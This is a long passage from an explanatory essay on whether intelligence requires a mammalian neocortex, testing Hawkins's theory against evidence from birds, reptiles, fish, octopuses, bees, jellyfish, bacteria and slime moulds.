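*Science* published three further studies in February 2025, which Quanta Magazine summarises. Together, the studies examined both the adult circuits that Karten focused on and the embryonic origins that Puelles focused on.

| Team | Animals | What the team measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues | Chickens, mice and geckos | When and where the neurons of the pallium form in the embryo, and where they end up | The mature circuits are alike, but they form at different times, in different orders and in different regions |
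| Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues | Birds, compared with lizards and mice | Which genes are active in individual cells, in embryos and adults | The neocortex and the ridge have similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron |
| Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues | Chickens, mice and humans | Stretches of DNA that control genes, which they compared with deep learning | Birds and mammals share some of this genetic control |

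Zaremba's team also found that bird neurons from different parts of the embryo can develop into the same adult type. This weakens the assumption behind Puelles's method, that the embryonic region a cell comes from determines what it becomes. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, were much the same in birds and mammals.

Most of this evidence suggests that the circuits evolved separately from shared materials. Specialists still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches thinks Puelles was, Güntürkün thinks the results fit Karten's view better, and García-Moreno says that "both of them were right; none of them was wrong".

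#### A shared algorithm without a shared organ

The wings of birds and bats are a good parallel. Both animals inherited a forelimb from a common ancestor that could not fly, and each lineage turned the limb into a wing in its own way. The origins of the two wings therefore need separate explanations, but the same theory can explain how both produce lift.

Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, and the 2025 studies suggest that each lineage evolved its own sensory circuits from it. The neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge are therefore not the same organ. But if evolution twice arrived at similar connections using different neurons, the connections probably matter more to the result than the type of neuron. An algorithm requires signals to interact in the right way, and different types of cell can make that happen.

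This evidence supports a shared algorithm but doesn't prove one. Two circuits with similar wiring can compute different things if their connections differ in strength, and the extra feedback in birds might also change what the circuit computes. The evidence also comes only from sensory areas, which contribute least to planning in crows and apes. Nobody has yet mapped the network inside the crow's nidopallium caudolaterale in comparable detail.

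### Lizards, tortoises and goldfish

Hawkins and Blakeslee doubted that a lizard could remember a maze from one visit to the next. In 2012, Lara LaDage and colleagues tested side-blotched lizards in a Barnes maze, a standard memory test for rodents. The maze is an open platform with many holes around the edge, only one of which leads to shelter. The lizards learned where that hole was. Earlier studies had often found no spatial memory in lizards, so the result may not hold for every species or task, but it refutes the general claim that lizards cannot remember a maze.

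Manuel Leal and Brian Powell, also in 2012, gave Puerto Rican tree lizards a problem they would not meet in nature. Food lay in a well covered by a tight-fitting plastic disc. Some lizards removed the disc by biting it or levering it up with their snouts. They also learned which of two discs hid the food, and some switched when the experimenters reversed the rule. Reversal is a common test of flexibility because the animal has to give up a response that used to work.

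The evidence from tortoises is similar but comes from even fewer animals. In 2007 Anna Wilkinson and colleagues tested a single red-footed tortoise in a maze with eight arms, each with food at the end, so the most efficient method was to visit each arm once. The tortoise did better than chance, apparently by using landmarks in the room. When a curtain hid the landmarks, it switched to visiting the neighbouring arm each time. Wilkinson's group later found, surprisingly for a species that is not especially social, that tortoises could learn a route around a barrier by watching another tortoise. Tortoises that had not seen a demonstration failed.

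Goldfish are more distantly related to us than any reptile is. Fernando Rodríguez and colleagues trained them in a plus-shaped maze, where some fish learned to go to a fixed place in the room. These fish still swam to the right place when they started from a new position, so they could not have been repeating a sequence of turns. In 2002 the group showed that this ability depends on a part of the goldfish pallium that probably corresponds to the hippocampus. Damage there impaired learning about places but left the fish able to approach a visible cue. Turtles with damage to the matching part of their cortex had the same impairment.

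These experiments contradict what the 2004 book says about lizards, but they support his later theory, in which reference frames derive from much older mechanisms for navigation. Turtles and goldfish seem to have such mechanisms. The mechanisms lie outside the regions proposed as counterparts of the neocortex, as his theory would lead us to expect.

The evidence does not show that reptiles and fish are as intelligent as crows. A lizard that lifts a disc has solved one problem, and no reptile has yet passed nearly as wide a range of tests as ravens have. A large neocortex, or a large pallium in birds, may well explain that range. But memory for places, reversal learning and some learning from others evidently require neither.

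### Mammals without a neocortex

Rats whose neocortex has been removed still walk, groom, eat and mate, although often clumsily. In the 1970s, David Oakley and others showed that rabbits and rats could also learn without a neocortex. Rabbits learned to close an eyelid at a signal that predicted a mild shock or a puff of air, and rats learned to perform an action for a reward.

Rats without a neocortex lose some abilities. Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb (1984) trained such rats in a pool with a resting platform. The rats learned to swim to a platform they could see but not to remember the position of a hidden one. Goldfish, which have no neocortex, can learn a position in a maze, so the rats did worse than goldfish at this kind of learning.

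This comparison shows why removing a part of the brain is a poor way to find out whether intelligence requires it. A rat's hippocampus normally receives much of its information about the world through the cortex. Removing the cortex cuts off that information, so the rat may fail to remember places even if its hippocampus still works. In a goldfish, the information arrives by another route. The experiment therefore shows that a rat's brain depends on the neocortex to remember places, but not what remembering places requires in general.

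In a more selective experiment, Risa Kawai and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice with a precise pause in between. Rats that lost their motor cortex after training could still perform the skill, but rats that lost it beforehand could not learn the timing. In this case, the neocortex seems to have helped older parts of the brain learn the skill. This agrees with Hawkins's emphasis on learning, but it also means that mammals may depend less on the neocortex while performing a skill than he suggests.

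### What birds refute

Birds show that complex cognition does not need a six-layered neocortex, whether or not ravens truly plan. If ravens do plan, they do so without a neocortex. If they pass the planning tests by association, Lind's simulations suggest that apes might too, and the tests then give no reason to rank a chimpanzee above a raven. Only an ability that apes have in full and crows lack would overturn this conclusion, and the reviews of many domains have not found a clear candidate.

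Evidence from birds also refutes a weaker claim, that complex cognition needs columns in the part of the brain where it takes place. The neurons that tracked the crows' decisions about moving dots lay outside the sensory areas that have columns. Human abstract thought may still depend on columns, as Hawkins proposes, but abstract thought in general cannot require them unless crows are incapable of it.

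The claim that a working neocortex is sufficient for intelligence, given the rest of a mammal's brain, still stands. So does Byrnes's view that birds and mammals inherited a common kind of learning tissue, since the 2025 studies concern when the circuits form and from what cells, and provide little evidence about how those circuits learn. Güntürkün's four shared features also remain plausible.

Hawkins's claim about reference frames has also not been refuted, because hardly anyone has tested it in birds. Hannah Payne and colleagues reported in 2021 that titmice, small birds that hide food, have hippocampal neurons that fire in particular places, as rats do. These neurons map the bird's surroundings, which Hawkins would expect in any animal that moves. His theory also requires neurons that represent locations on an object. An experimenter could look for them by recording from a crow's nidopallium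 caudolaterale while the crow explores a familiar tool with its beak. If some cells fired for the tip of the tool however the crow held it, that would be the first good evidence for the theory from a brain without a neocortex. If careful recordings found no such cells in birds that could still use the tool, reference frames would seem to be only one of several ways of knowing an object.

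## Octopuses, insects and jellyfish

Octopuses, bees and jellyfish have neurons but no pallium, so a defender of Hawkins or Byrnes can't attribute their learning to tissue they share with mammals. The defender can suggest that explanation for crows, lizards and goldfish, which have no neocortex but inherited a pallium from the same ancestor as mammals.

### Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms

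An octopus has about 500 million neurons, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, while a bee has about one million. Roughly two thirds of the octopus's neurons are in its arms, most of the rest are in two large lobes behind the eyes, and only about 50 million are in the central brain. *Cephalopod Brains* describes the central brain as a series of fused lobes above and below the gullet.

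Octopus arms can do a lot on their own. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerves between an arm and the brain and could still trigger a normal reaching movement by stimulating the arm.

Hawkins developed his theory by thinking about a finger touching a cup, so an octopus feeling an object with its suckers is a natural test of it. In the 1950s and 1960s, Martin Wells trained octopuses that could not see to accept one cylinder and reject another. They could tell cylinders apart by how much of the surface was grooved, but not by the direction of the grooves, and they could not learn to distinguish heavy objects from light ones. Wells concluded that information about the position of the arms doesn't reach the parts of the brain that learn. If so, an octopus learns to recognize objects by their texture without recording where their features are, and therefore without the reference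 frames that Hawkins considers essential.

Later experiments by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues count against Wells's conclusion. They reported in 2011 that octopuses could guide one arm through a maze to a target they could see, and in 2020 that octopuses could learn, by feel alone, which branch of an opaque maze to push an arm into. Some information about the arm must therefore reach the central brain. It is still unclear whether octopuses use it to learn the shapes of objects.

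### The vertical lobe

The vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus's brain, contains 25 million cells, about half of all the cells in the central brain. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* notes that octopuses form new memories poorly after surgeons remove this lobe.

*Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2023) maps the wiring in a piece of the lobe less than half a millimetre long, using electron microscope images of 892 thin slices. About 1.8 million fibres enter the lobe, carrying mainly visual information that other lobes have already processed. Each fibre connects to about twelve small neurons called simple amacrine cells, which make up 89 per cent of the lobe. When a fibre is very active, its connections to these cells become stronger and stay that way, which neuroscientists call long-term potentiation. Bidel and colleagues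 think this is how the lobe stores a memory.

The simple amacrine cells pass their signals to far fewer large neurons, which are the lobe's only output. A second group, the complex amacrine cells, makes up less than 2 per cent of the total. Each collects signals from dozens or hundreds of fibres and probably inhibits the large neurons. This would subtract the general level of activity, so that the response to a particular sight stands out even if the light changes. Other fibres release chemical messengers that probably signal reward or punishment.

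The wiring is unusual because each simple amacrine cell receives input from only one fibre. In most circuits of this type, cells in the middle layer combine several inputs, so a cell can respond to a conjunction such as "red and round". A cell with one input can't do this. Bidel and colleagues suggest that bundles of neighbouring amacrine cells, which form rough columns, together combine inputs as an "association module". This is a reasonable guess from anatomy, but nobody has yet recorded such a bundle forming an association.

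### An octopus that watched and cuttlefish that waited

In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses can learn by watching one another. The researchers trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. Untrained octopuses watched four trials from a neighbouring tank and then faced both balls on their own. Most attacked the same colour as the octopus they had watched, without any reward, and they learned faster than the trained animals had.

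Critics objected that seeing another octopus seize a ball may only draw the observer's attention to that kind of ball, so it could choose the right colour without understanding that the attack had brought food. They also doubted that an animal that lives alone would have evolved to learn from others. The second objection is weaker, because tortoises are not especially social either, and they learned a route by watching. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) likewise treats octopuses, squid and cuttlefish as an origin of intelligence without the complex social life of many mammals and birds. But the experiment's design cannot rule out the first objection.

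There is more recent evidence of self-control in cuttlefish, which are relatives of octopuses. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) offered each animal two transparent chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that the cuttlefish could eat immediately. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred, but this chamber opened only after a delay and only if the cuttlefish had left the prawn alone. The delay started at ten seconds and increased in ten-second steps. All six cuttlefish learned to wait, and their limits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp was visible but permanently out of reach, they mostly took the prawn without waiting, so their earlier waiting was not just a lack of interest in the prawn.

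Rats, chickens and pigeons can wait only a few seconds in such tests, while chimpanzees and crows can wait for minutes. But Schnell explains in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self control like chimps and crows* that cuttlefish stay motionless in camouflage for long periods to avoid predators, and forage only in short bouts. A cuttlefish that waits for better prey could get more from each bout and spend less time exposed to predators. The waiting may therefore be specific to feeding, and tell us little about cuttlefish's self-control in general.

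The same cuttlefish also took a reversal test, in which they learned that one of two coloured markers led to food and then that the other one did. Those that learned faster also waited longer. Studies of chimpanzees had found a similar link, which suggests that both tests draw on a shared ability. But a correlation among six animals can't establish much, and the sample left out two cuttlefish that refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*.

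Unwilling animals are a common problem in this field. When Peter Dews tried to teach three octopuses to pull a lever for food in 1959, one of them broke the lever. *NSF Workshop Report* describes much of the older work on octopus behaviour as anecdotal and below the standards of vertebrate research. The evidence for general intelligence in octopuses is therefore weaker than their reputation suggests.

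### How a bee links a smell with sugar

Bees are easier to study. A bee in a harness will extend its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae, and after a few trials in which an odour comes just before the sugar, it extends its tongue to the odour alone. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, reviews how the bee's brain forms this link:

1. Receptors on the antennae respond to the odour and activate some of the 165 or so clusters in the antennal lobe, the first processing centre for smell. Each odour activates its own pattern of clusters.
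2. Fibres carry the pattern to the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that also receive signals from the eyes and from touch. There, only a small fraction of the neurons, called Kenyon cells, respond to any one odour.
3. Sugar excites a neuron called VUMmx1, which has branches in both the antennal lobes and the mushroom bodies. It belongs to a class of neurons that release octopamine, a chemical messenger.
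4. If the octopamine arrives just after the odour, it changes how the neurons in these places respond to that odour. The odour can then trigger the tongue by itself.

In 1993 Martin Hammer tested the third step by stimulating VUMmx1 electrically instead of giving the bee sugar. Bees learned the odour if the stimulation followed it, but not if the stimulation came first. In trained bees, the neuron also responded to the learned odour and reacted much less to the sugar that followed. Sugar after an unrewarded odour still excited it. This pattern resembles what Hawkins meant by prediction in the example of the altered door.

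Bees also store associations outside the mushroom bodies. When experimenters silenced the mushroom bodies with an anaesthetic, bees could still learn that odours A and B brought sugar while a mixture of C and D did not. They could not learn that A and B each brought sugar but their mixture did not.

The second problem is harder for a simple reason. Suppose that a bee adds up the values of the odours it smells and responds if the total exceeds some positive threshold. If A and B each exceed the threshold, their sum must exceed it too, so the bee will always respond to the mixture. It can solve the problem only if the mixture produces an extra signal of its own:

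value of mixture = value of A + value of B + value of the combination

If A and B are worth 1 each and their combination is worth −2, the total is zero and the bee does not extend its tongue. Experiments on bees fit this account. The mushroom bodies therefore seem to matter most when a combination means something different from its parts, as often happens with flowers that share some of their scents.

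### Same and different

In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees can learn the relations "same" and "different". A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and one with another. The matching arm held sugar water for some bees, and the non-matching arm for others. The sample and the rewarded side changed between trials, so the bees couldn't succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

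After 60 training trials, the bees trained on colours were tested on striped patterns, and vice versa, without any reward. They chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Bees that learned to match odours could also match colours. According to *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, nobody had shown this transfer between senses even in non-human primates.

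One suggested explanation was flower constancy, the habit of staying with one kind of flower as long as it provides a reward. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) argues that flower constancy depends on a reward from the flower, and the sample in the maze gave none. Flower constancy also cannot explain how bees learned to choose the arm that did not match. This is a good reply, but it does not address a simpler rival explanation.

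*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the mushroom bodies that learns both rules without any representation of sameness. Kenyon cells are known to respond up to 50 per cent less to a repeated stimulus, and the model uses this property. A group of inhibitory neurons adds up the Kenyon cells' activity and fires only when the total is high, so it fires for anything new but not for anything the bee has just encountered. Training links this signal to avoidance for the "same" rule and to approach for the "different" rule. Since the signal is the same for a new colour, pattern or odour, the rule transfers between them at once. The model learned about as fast as the real bees and made about as many mistakes.

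The model has difficulties. The drop in the Kenyon cells' response lasts for several minutes, but real bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. Cope and colleagues' model also favours new stimuli at the start of training. They see signs of this in the 2001 data, whereas Giurfa says the first choices in some of these tasks are random. Bees can also match two or three items to the same number of items with different colours and shapes. A sense of familiarity would explain this only if the bee already had neurons that respond to number.

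Even so, the model shows that an animal would not need a few hundred lines of wiring diagram to pass the standard test of an abstract concept. A bee might pass by telling familiar things from new ones. If the test is that easy, passing it is also weak evidence of general intelligence in a monkey or a crow.

### Rolling balls and opening boxes

Bumblebees have also learned tasks unlike anything they do in nature. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues taught bees to move a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. One group watched a trained bee do it three times, a second saw the ball move by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet, and a third saw no demonstration. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How smart is a bumblebee?*, all ten bees in the first group learned the task, compared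 with eight of ten in the second and three of ten in the third.

The demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls. When the observers could later move any of the three, seven of the ten chose the nearest, though they had never seen a bee move it. If ten bees picked balls at random, seven or more would choose the nearest only about one time in fifty. Some bees chose the nearest ball even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved.

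These bees had clearly not memorised a sequence of movements, but they may not have worked out a better method either. If a bee has learned that a ball in the centre brings sugar, and it starts with the first ball it reaches, it will often use the nearest one. The movement itself may not be entirely new. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher at the University of Sussex, told Science News that bees drag nest material while walking backwards (*Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*).

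Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, wanted a task that no bee could work out by itself. They built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes without a demonstrator, two for 36 hours in total and one for 72, and no bee opened one. Bees can solve simpler puzzles, since 13 bees from two earlier colonies had opened a one-step box, which Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*.

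Even the demonstrators could learn the two-step task only after the experimenters put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then each foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of them learned to open the box alone, without receiving a reward for the first step.

Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs in separate movements, while others squeezed through both in one go. All five learners had watched squeezers, which suggests how they learned. Observers often followed close behind the demonstrator, so a bee behind a squeezer made almost the same movement and reached the sugar seconds later. This in effect turned the two steps into one, which ordinary association can handle. Bridges and colleagues offer this explanation, and it's the simplest, but the numbers are small. If technique made no difference, all five learners would still have watched squeezers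 about one time in twelve.

Bridges and colleagues emphasise that learning from others what an individual could not work out alone was thought to be unique to humans. Their bees did learn such a behaviour. But they may have learned it because a companion led them through the right movements, in which case their success depended more on the company of other bees than on any individual's reasoning.

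### Jellyfish that learned to keep their distance

Vertebrates, molluscs and insects all belong to the Bilateria. Jellyfish branched off before that group arose, and they have no central brain. The Caribbean box jellyfish has 24 eyes, on four knobs called rhopalia that hang from its bell. Each rhopalium contains about a thousand neurons. The jellyfish hunts among mangrove roots and has to avoid swimming into them.

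A root looks darker against the water when it is close, so the jellyfish can judge distance by contrast. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey stripes on the wall, which looked like distant roots. At first the animals bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they were bumping into it half as often and turning away in time about four times as often. Jellyfish in a tank with plain grey walls didn't improve.

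The team then removed single rhopalia and showed them moving grey bars. The rhopalia did not respond until the experimenters paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision. After five sessions, they began to signal an evasive turn in response to the bars alone. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that when the bars and pulses did not coincide, the rhopalia became no more responsive than usual. This control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that shocks make the tissue more likely to react to anything.

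The result surprised some biologists because earlier attempts to show associative learning in jellyfish and their relatives had mostly failed. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* found only one positive report, on a sea anemone, and later experiments had not replicated it. Bielecki infers that learning has been part of nerve cells since nervous systems began. That is possible, but the box jellyfish has unusually good eyes and an unusually demanding habitat, so it might have evolved the ability separately.

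The jellyfish's learning was also very narrow. It already made an evasive turn in response to contrast, and experience only lowered the contrast needed to trigger the turn. Byrnes would probably class this with the mouse circuit that tallies fights won.

### Do these skills reach beyond food and navigation?

Most of the experiments above involve finding food, and the jellyfish's task is to steer. The other well-known results also involve finding food or steering. For example, in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, cuttlefish had to remember where two kinds of prey appeared and how long each took to return. Giurfa suggests that even the relations "same" and "above" may help bees keep to a route when landmarks change their appearance.

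This is partly an artefact of method, because food is the easiest reward to offer, and crows worked for food too. It matters more whether an animal can apply what it learned to a different kind of problem, and bees have done this better than octopuses. Bees have transferred a rule from odours to colours, and bees trained to choose the card with fewer dots treated an empty card as having fewer than one. But bees that learned that a sign meant two items couldn't choose the sign when they were shown two items. Many other animals fail similar tests, so this doesn't place bees below them, but it suggests that the bees had learned a one-way link rather than a symbol.

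Some behaviour has no obvious connection with food. Octopuses sometimes play with objects, and in 2022 a team in London reported that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls without a reward. Play may help animals learn about objects in general, though nobody has shown this in octopuses or bumblebees.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, would reject the question as posed. They argue that we cannot separate an animal's intelligence from its senses and its way of moving, and that researchers check other species against a list of human abilities. They point out that crows are called "feathered apes" but nobody calls humans bony octopuses. They are right that an octopus may be flexible in ways that a test designed for primates would miss. But the bees that transferred a rule from smell to sight are a problem for their argument, because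 a rule that works for both senses can't be tied to either one.

The larger gap is in the evidence, because reviewers have compared corvids with primates across 28 domains, but no one has tested octopuses or bees as broadly. The evidence so far suggests that bees can learn some surprisingly abstract rules, each after dozens of trials. Octopuses have 500 times as many neurons as bees, but they probably haven't had a fair test yet.

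### Three repeated circuits

The vertical lobe, the mushroom body and the cortical column all consist of parts that repeat many times and change with experience, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Vertical lobe | Mushroom body | Cortical column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main repeated part | Simple amacrine cells, in bundles | Kenyon cells | A vertical circuit through six layers |
| Inputs to a typical cell | One fibre | Several; about six in fruit flies | Thousands |
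| Direction of signals | Almost entirely forwards | Forwards, with inhibitory feedback | Forwards and backwards |
| Signal for location on an object | None known | None known | Proposed by Hawkins |

*Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) compares the octopus's vertical lobe and the insect's mushroom body with the mammalian cerebellum, which resembles them more closely than the neocortex does. In all three, signals spread from a small number of fibres to many small cells, then converge on a few output cells. This spreading makes similar inputs easier to tell apart, and adjusting the connections lets the animal attach a different response to each.

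Very different animals have large, repetitive circuits that store what usually follows what, and the bee's VUMmx1 neuron even responds differently to expected and unexpected sugar. This is reasonable support for the broad theory that intelligence is the use of memory to predict. It doesn't support the narrow theory, in which Hawkins's columns learn by joining features to locations, because no one has found that operation in the octopus's vertical lobe or the insect's mushroom body. Insects keep track of direction as they move, but they do so with neurons in a separate structure, the central complex. This fits Hawkins's view that maps for navigation are ancient, but it doesn't show that insects use such maps to understand anything else.

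Byrnes suspects that his learner is older than the vertebrates. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that cells in the octopus's vertical lobe use many of the same genes as a type of Kenyon cell in flies, and mentions a suggestion that mushroom bodies share an origin with similar structures in marine worms. In 2010 Raju Tomer and colleagues found that the mushroom bodies of one such worm develop with a combination of genes much like that of the vertebrate pallium. If all these structures descend from one ancestral centre, Byrnes could be right. But separate lineages can also recruit the same genes for similar cells. Octopuses and flies are also more closely related to each other than to us, so a shared origin for their structures would not by itself include the pallium.

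The octopus also complicates Byrnes's account of how the learner works. He expects a learner to mix its inputs in many combinations, but the octopus's simple amacrine cells don't mix them at all. The mixing may happen in the bundles or at the output cells. If it doesn't happen anywhere, the octopus learns in a way that Byrnes did not anticipate.

Bees match only part of Güntürkün and his colleagues' list of features that are hard to replace. Like octopuses, they have many neurons between the senses and the muscles, as the list requires. But in bees, octopamine does much of the reward signalling that the list assigns to dopamine. The requirement may be for some chemical that marks success, which in vertebrates is dopamine. And if Cope and colleagues are right, a bee holds a sample in mind through a weaker neural response when the sample reappears, without the bursts of activity seen in monkeys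 and crows. These differences don't refute the list, because it concerns complex cognition, which bees may not have. An octopus that could plan as well as a raven would be much harder to reconcile with the list, but nobody has yet given an octopus the raven's test.

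## Slime moulds, plants and single cells

Bees, octopuses and even jellyfish learn with neurons, but slime moulds, plants and single-celled organisms have none. Hawkins and Blakeslee's three epochs imply that organisms without neurons can't learn.

The evidence against this varies widely in quality, and much depends on what counts as learning. In adaptation, a response to a new level of stimulation fades as the organism adjusts to that level. Habituation lasts longer, and the organism stops responding to one harmless stimulus while still responding to others. Associative learning requires the organism to link two events.

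### A memory of a few seconds

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thread-like flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run of about a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. Although the cell cannot steer, it reaches food by tumbling less often while the concentration of food is rising, which makes runs towards food last longer.

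To do this, the cell has to detect that the concentration is rising. It could compare its front with its back, but *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* cites classic experiments which showed that *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describe the chemistry:

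1. Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate makes the flagella turn clockwise. When CheA is less active, the cell therefore tumbles less.
3. Two other enzymes add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them. More tags make CheA more active again.
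4. The tagging brings the rate of tumbling back to normal, but with a delay.

The tags therefore reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the food on the receptors reflects the concentration now, and the rate of tumbling depends on the difference. Suppose the stored value moves halfway to the current concentration every second. If the concentration jumps from 10 to 12 and stays there, the difference is 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the cell soon tumbles as often as before. If the concentration keeps rising by 1 every second, the difference settles at 2, and runs stay long while the cell is heading the right way. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, call this a "derivative sensor" because it responds to the rate of change, not the level. According to *Twists and turns*, most bacteria tested can detect a very small percentage change whether the background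 concentration is low or 100,000 times higher.

The pond cell in *On Intelligence* detects food by the difference between one side of its body and the other, and its only memory is in its DNA. *E. coli* also inherits its method, but uses it to record its recent experience. Hawkins and Blakeslee were therefore wrong to suggest that such a cell has no memory outside its genes. They were closer to the truth in saying that it cannot learn to cope with a changed world, at least through this mechanism. The tags always have the same effect, so the cell could not use them to discover that a once harmless chemical now signals danger.

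Biologists disagree about whether to call this learning. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change of internal state that leads to an appropriate change in behaviour towards the same stimulus, and counts *E. coli* among single-celled learners. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) requires the change to be persistent, a standard that a change lasting a few seconds hardly meets. Nobody disputes that the adaptation occurs. Biologists know which enzymes are responsible, and *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* reports that bacteria missing some components of the system can evolve to regain part of the lost function.

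Bacteria may also have much longer memories. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes research in which bacteria learned from experience and stored memories across generations. Such a memory would fit neither of Hawkins's first two epochs, because the bacteria would acquire it from experience, without neurons, and pass it on to their descendants.

### How a slime mould gets through a maze

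The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. It spreads out as a sheet, which can cover several square metres, and moves its contents through a network of tubes.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a small maze and then placed food at two points. According to *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, the cell withdrew from the dead ends and detours and left only the shortest connection between the food. At two places in the maze, the cell could keep either of two routes. It kept the shorter route where the difference in length was about a fifth, but was roughly as likely to keep the longer one where the difference was only about 2 per cent.

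The walls of the tubes contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow wider, and tubes that carry little shrink. Atsushi Tero and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in 2007. Its simplest version has two rules:

flow through a tube = capacity × pressure difference ÷ length

rate of change of capacity = flow − capacity

Suppose two tubes connect the same two pieces of food, one twice as long as the other, and together they carry a fixed amount of fluid. If the tubes start with equal capacity, the short one carries twice as much fluid as the long one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each tube's capacity in the next round equal the flow it has just carried. The short tube now has twice the capacity and half the length of the long one, so it carries four times as much fluid, then eight times and sixteen times as much in the following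 rounds. The long tube soon disappears. Each tube responds only to its own flow, so no part of the cell measures or compares the routes.

The same arithmetic explains the cell's mistakes. When routes differ by 2 per cent, the shorter one's advantage grows by a factor of only 1.02 per round and takes about 35 rounds to reach two to one. By then, small irregularities in the tubes may have determined the outcome. Vincenzo Bonifaci, Kurt Mehlhorn and Girish Varma proved in 2012 that the idealised model, which has no such irregularities, always converges on the shortest path, whatever the network's layout.

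In 2010 Tero, Nakagaki and others put 36 pieces of food on a plate in the positions of cities around Tokyo. They lit the areas that stood for mountains and water, since slime moulds avoid light. A slime mould placed at Tokyo spread over the plate and then thinned out into a network. This network was about as efficient as the region's railways for a similar total length, although the railways were better protected against a broken link. The team reproduced such networks in a model by driving flow between different pairs of cities in turn, which kept several routes in use.

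#### Is this problem-solving?

Like a slime mould, a soap film stretched between pins shrinks into a network of short connections, but nobody credits the film with solving a problem. Obeying physics can't be the only reason to deny that the slime mould solves one, since a crow's neurons also obey physics.

A better approach is to interfere with the slime mould and see what happens, as Levin recommends. If an experimenter cuts the main tube while a side route survives, the model predicts that fluid will move to the side route and widen it. A living slime mould can also grow back into corridors it has left, so it can reach the same result by different means, which satisfies Levin's definition of intelligence to a small degree.

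The maze experiment doesn't show learning. The slime mould found the route while it was in the maze, using an inherited rule, and the experiment gave no evidence that practice in one maze would help it in another. The rule works well for one family of problems, but Hawkins asks for a general-purpose method of learning, so the experiment is not a counterexample to his view.

### Cold spells and bitter bridges

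Other experiments on slime moulds do test memory. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues let slime moulds crawl along a narrow lane in warm, moist air and then gave them three ten-minute spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, such as every hour. The cells slowed down during each spell. Afterwards the air stayed warm and moist, but many of the cells slowed down at about the time the next spell would have been due.

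The slime mould's behaviour resembles that of the New Yorkers who woke when their train did not come. Saigusa and colleagues suggested a simple mechanism, in which the cell contains many chemical rhythms of different speeds. Repeated spells synchronise the rhythms that have a matching period, and these stay in step for a while after the spells stop, much as a child's swing keeps its rhythm after someone stops pushing it. The experiment did not show that the cells registered the missing spell, so it is good evidence that they can keep time, but not that they expect the next spell.

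*Thoughts from the forest floor* describes a 2016 experiment in which Romain Boisseau and colleagues tested habituation in slime moulds. They separated the moulds from food by a bridge of jelly containing quinine, a bitter substance the cells normally avoid. Over five days of repeated crossings, the cells' avoidance gradually declined. Fatigue or dulled senses could explain this, so the researchers then tried caffeine, which slime moulds also avoid. Cells habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, whereas fatigue or dulled senses would have weakened the response to both.

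When a habituated slime mould fused with an untrained one, the combined cell kept the reduced response, so habituation can be passed on. Later work in Audrey Dussutour's laboratory found that slime moulds habituated to salt had absorbed some of it, and that untrained ones avoided salt less after being injected with it. This suggests that the absorbed salt acts as the memory. If so, the cell has learned less than the word "memory" implies. But every memory needs a physical store, and this one changes behaviour in a specific and lasting way.

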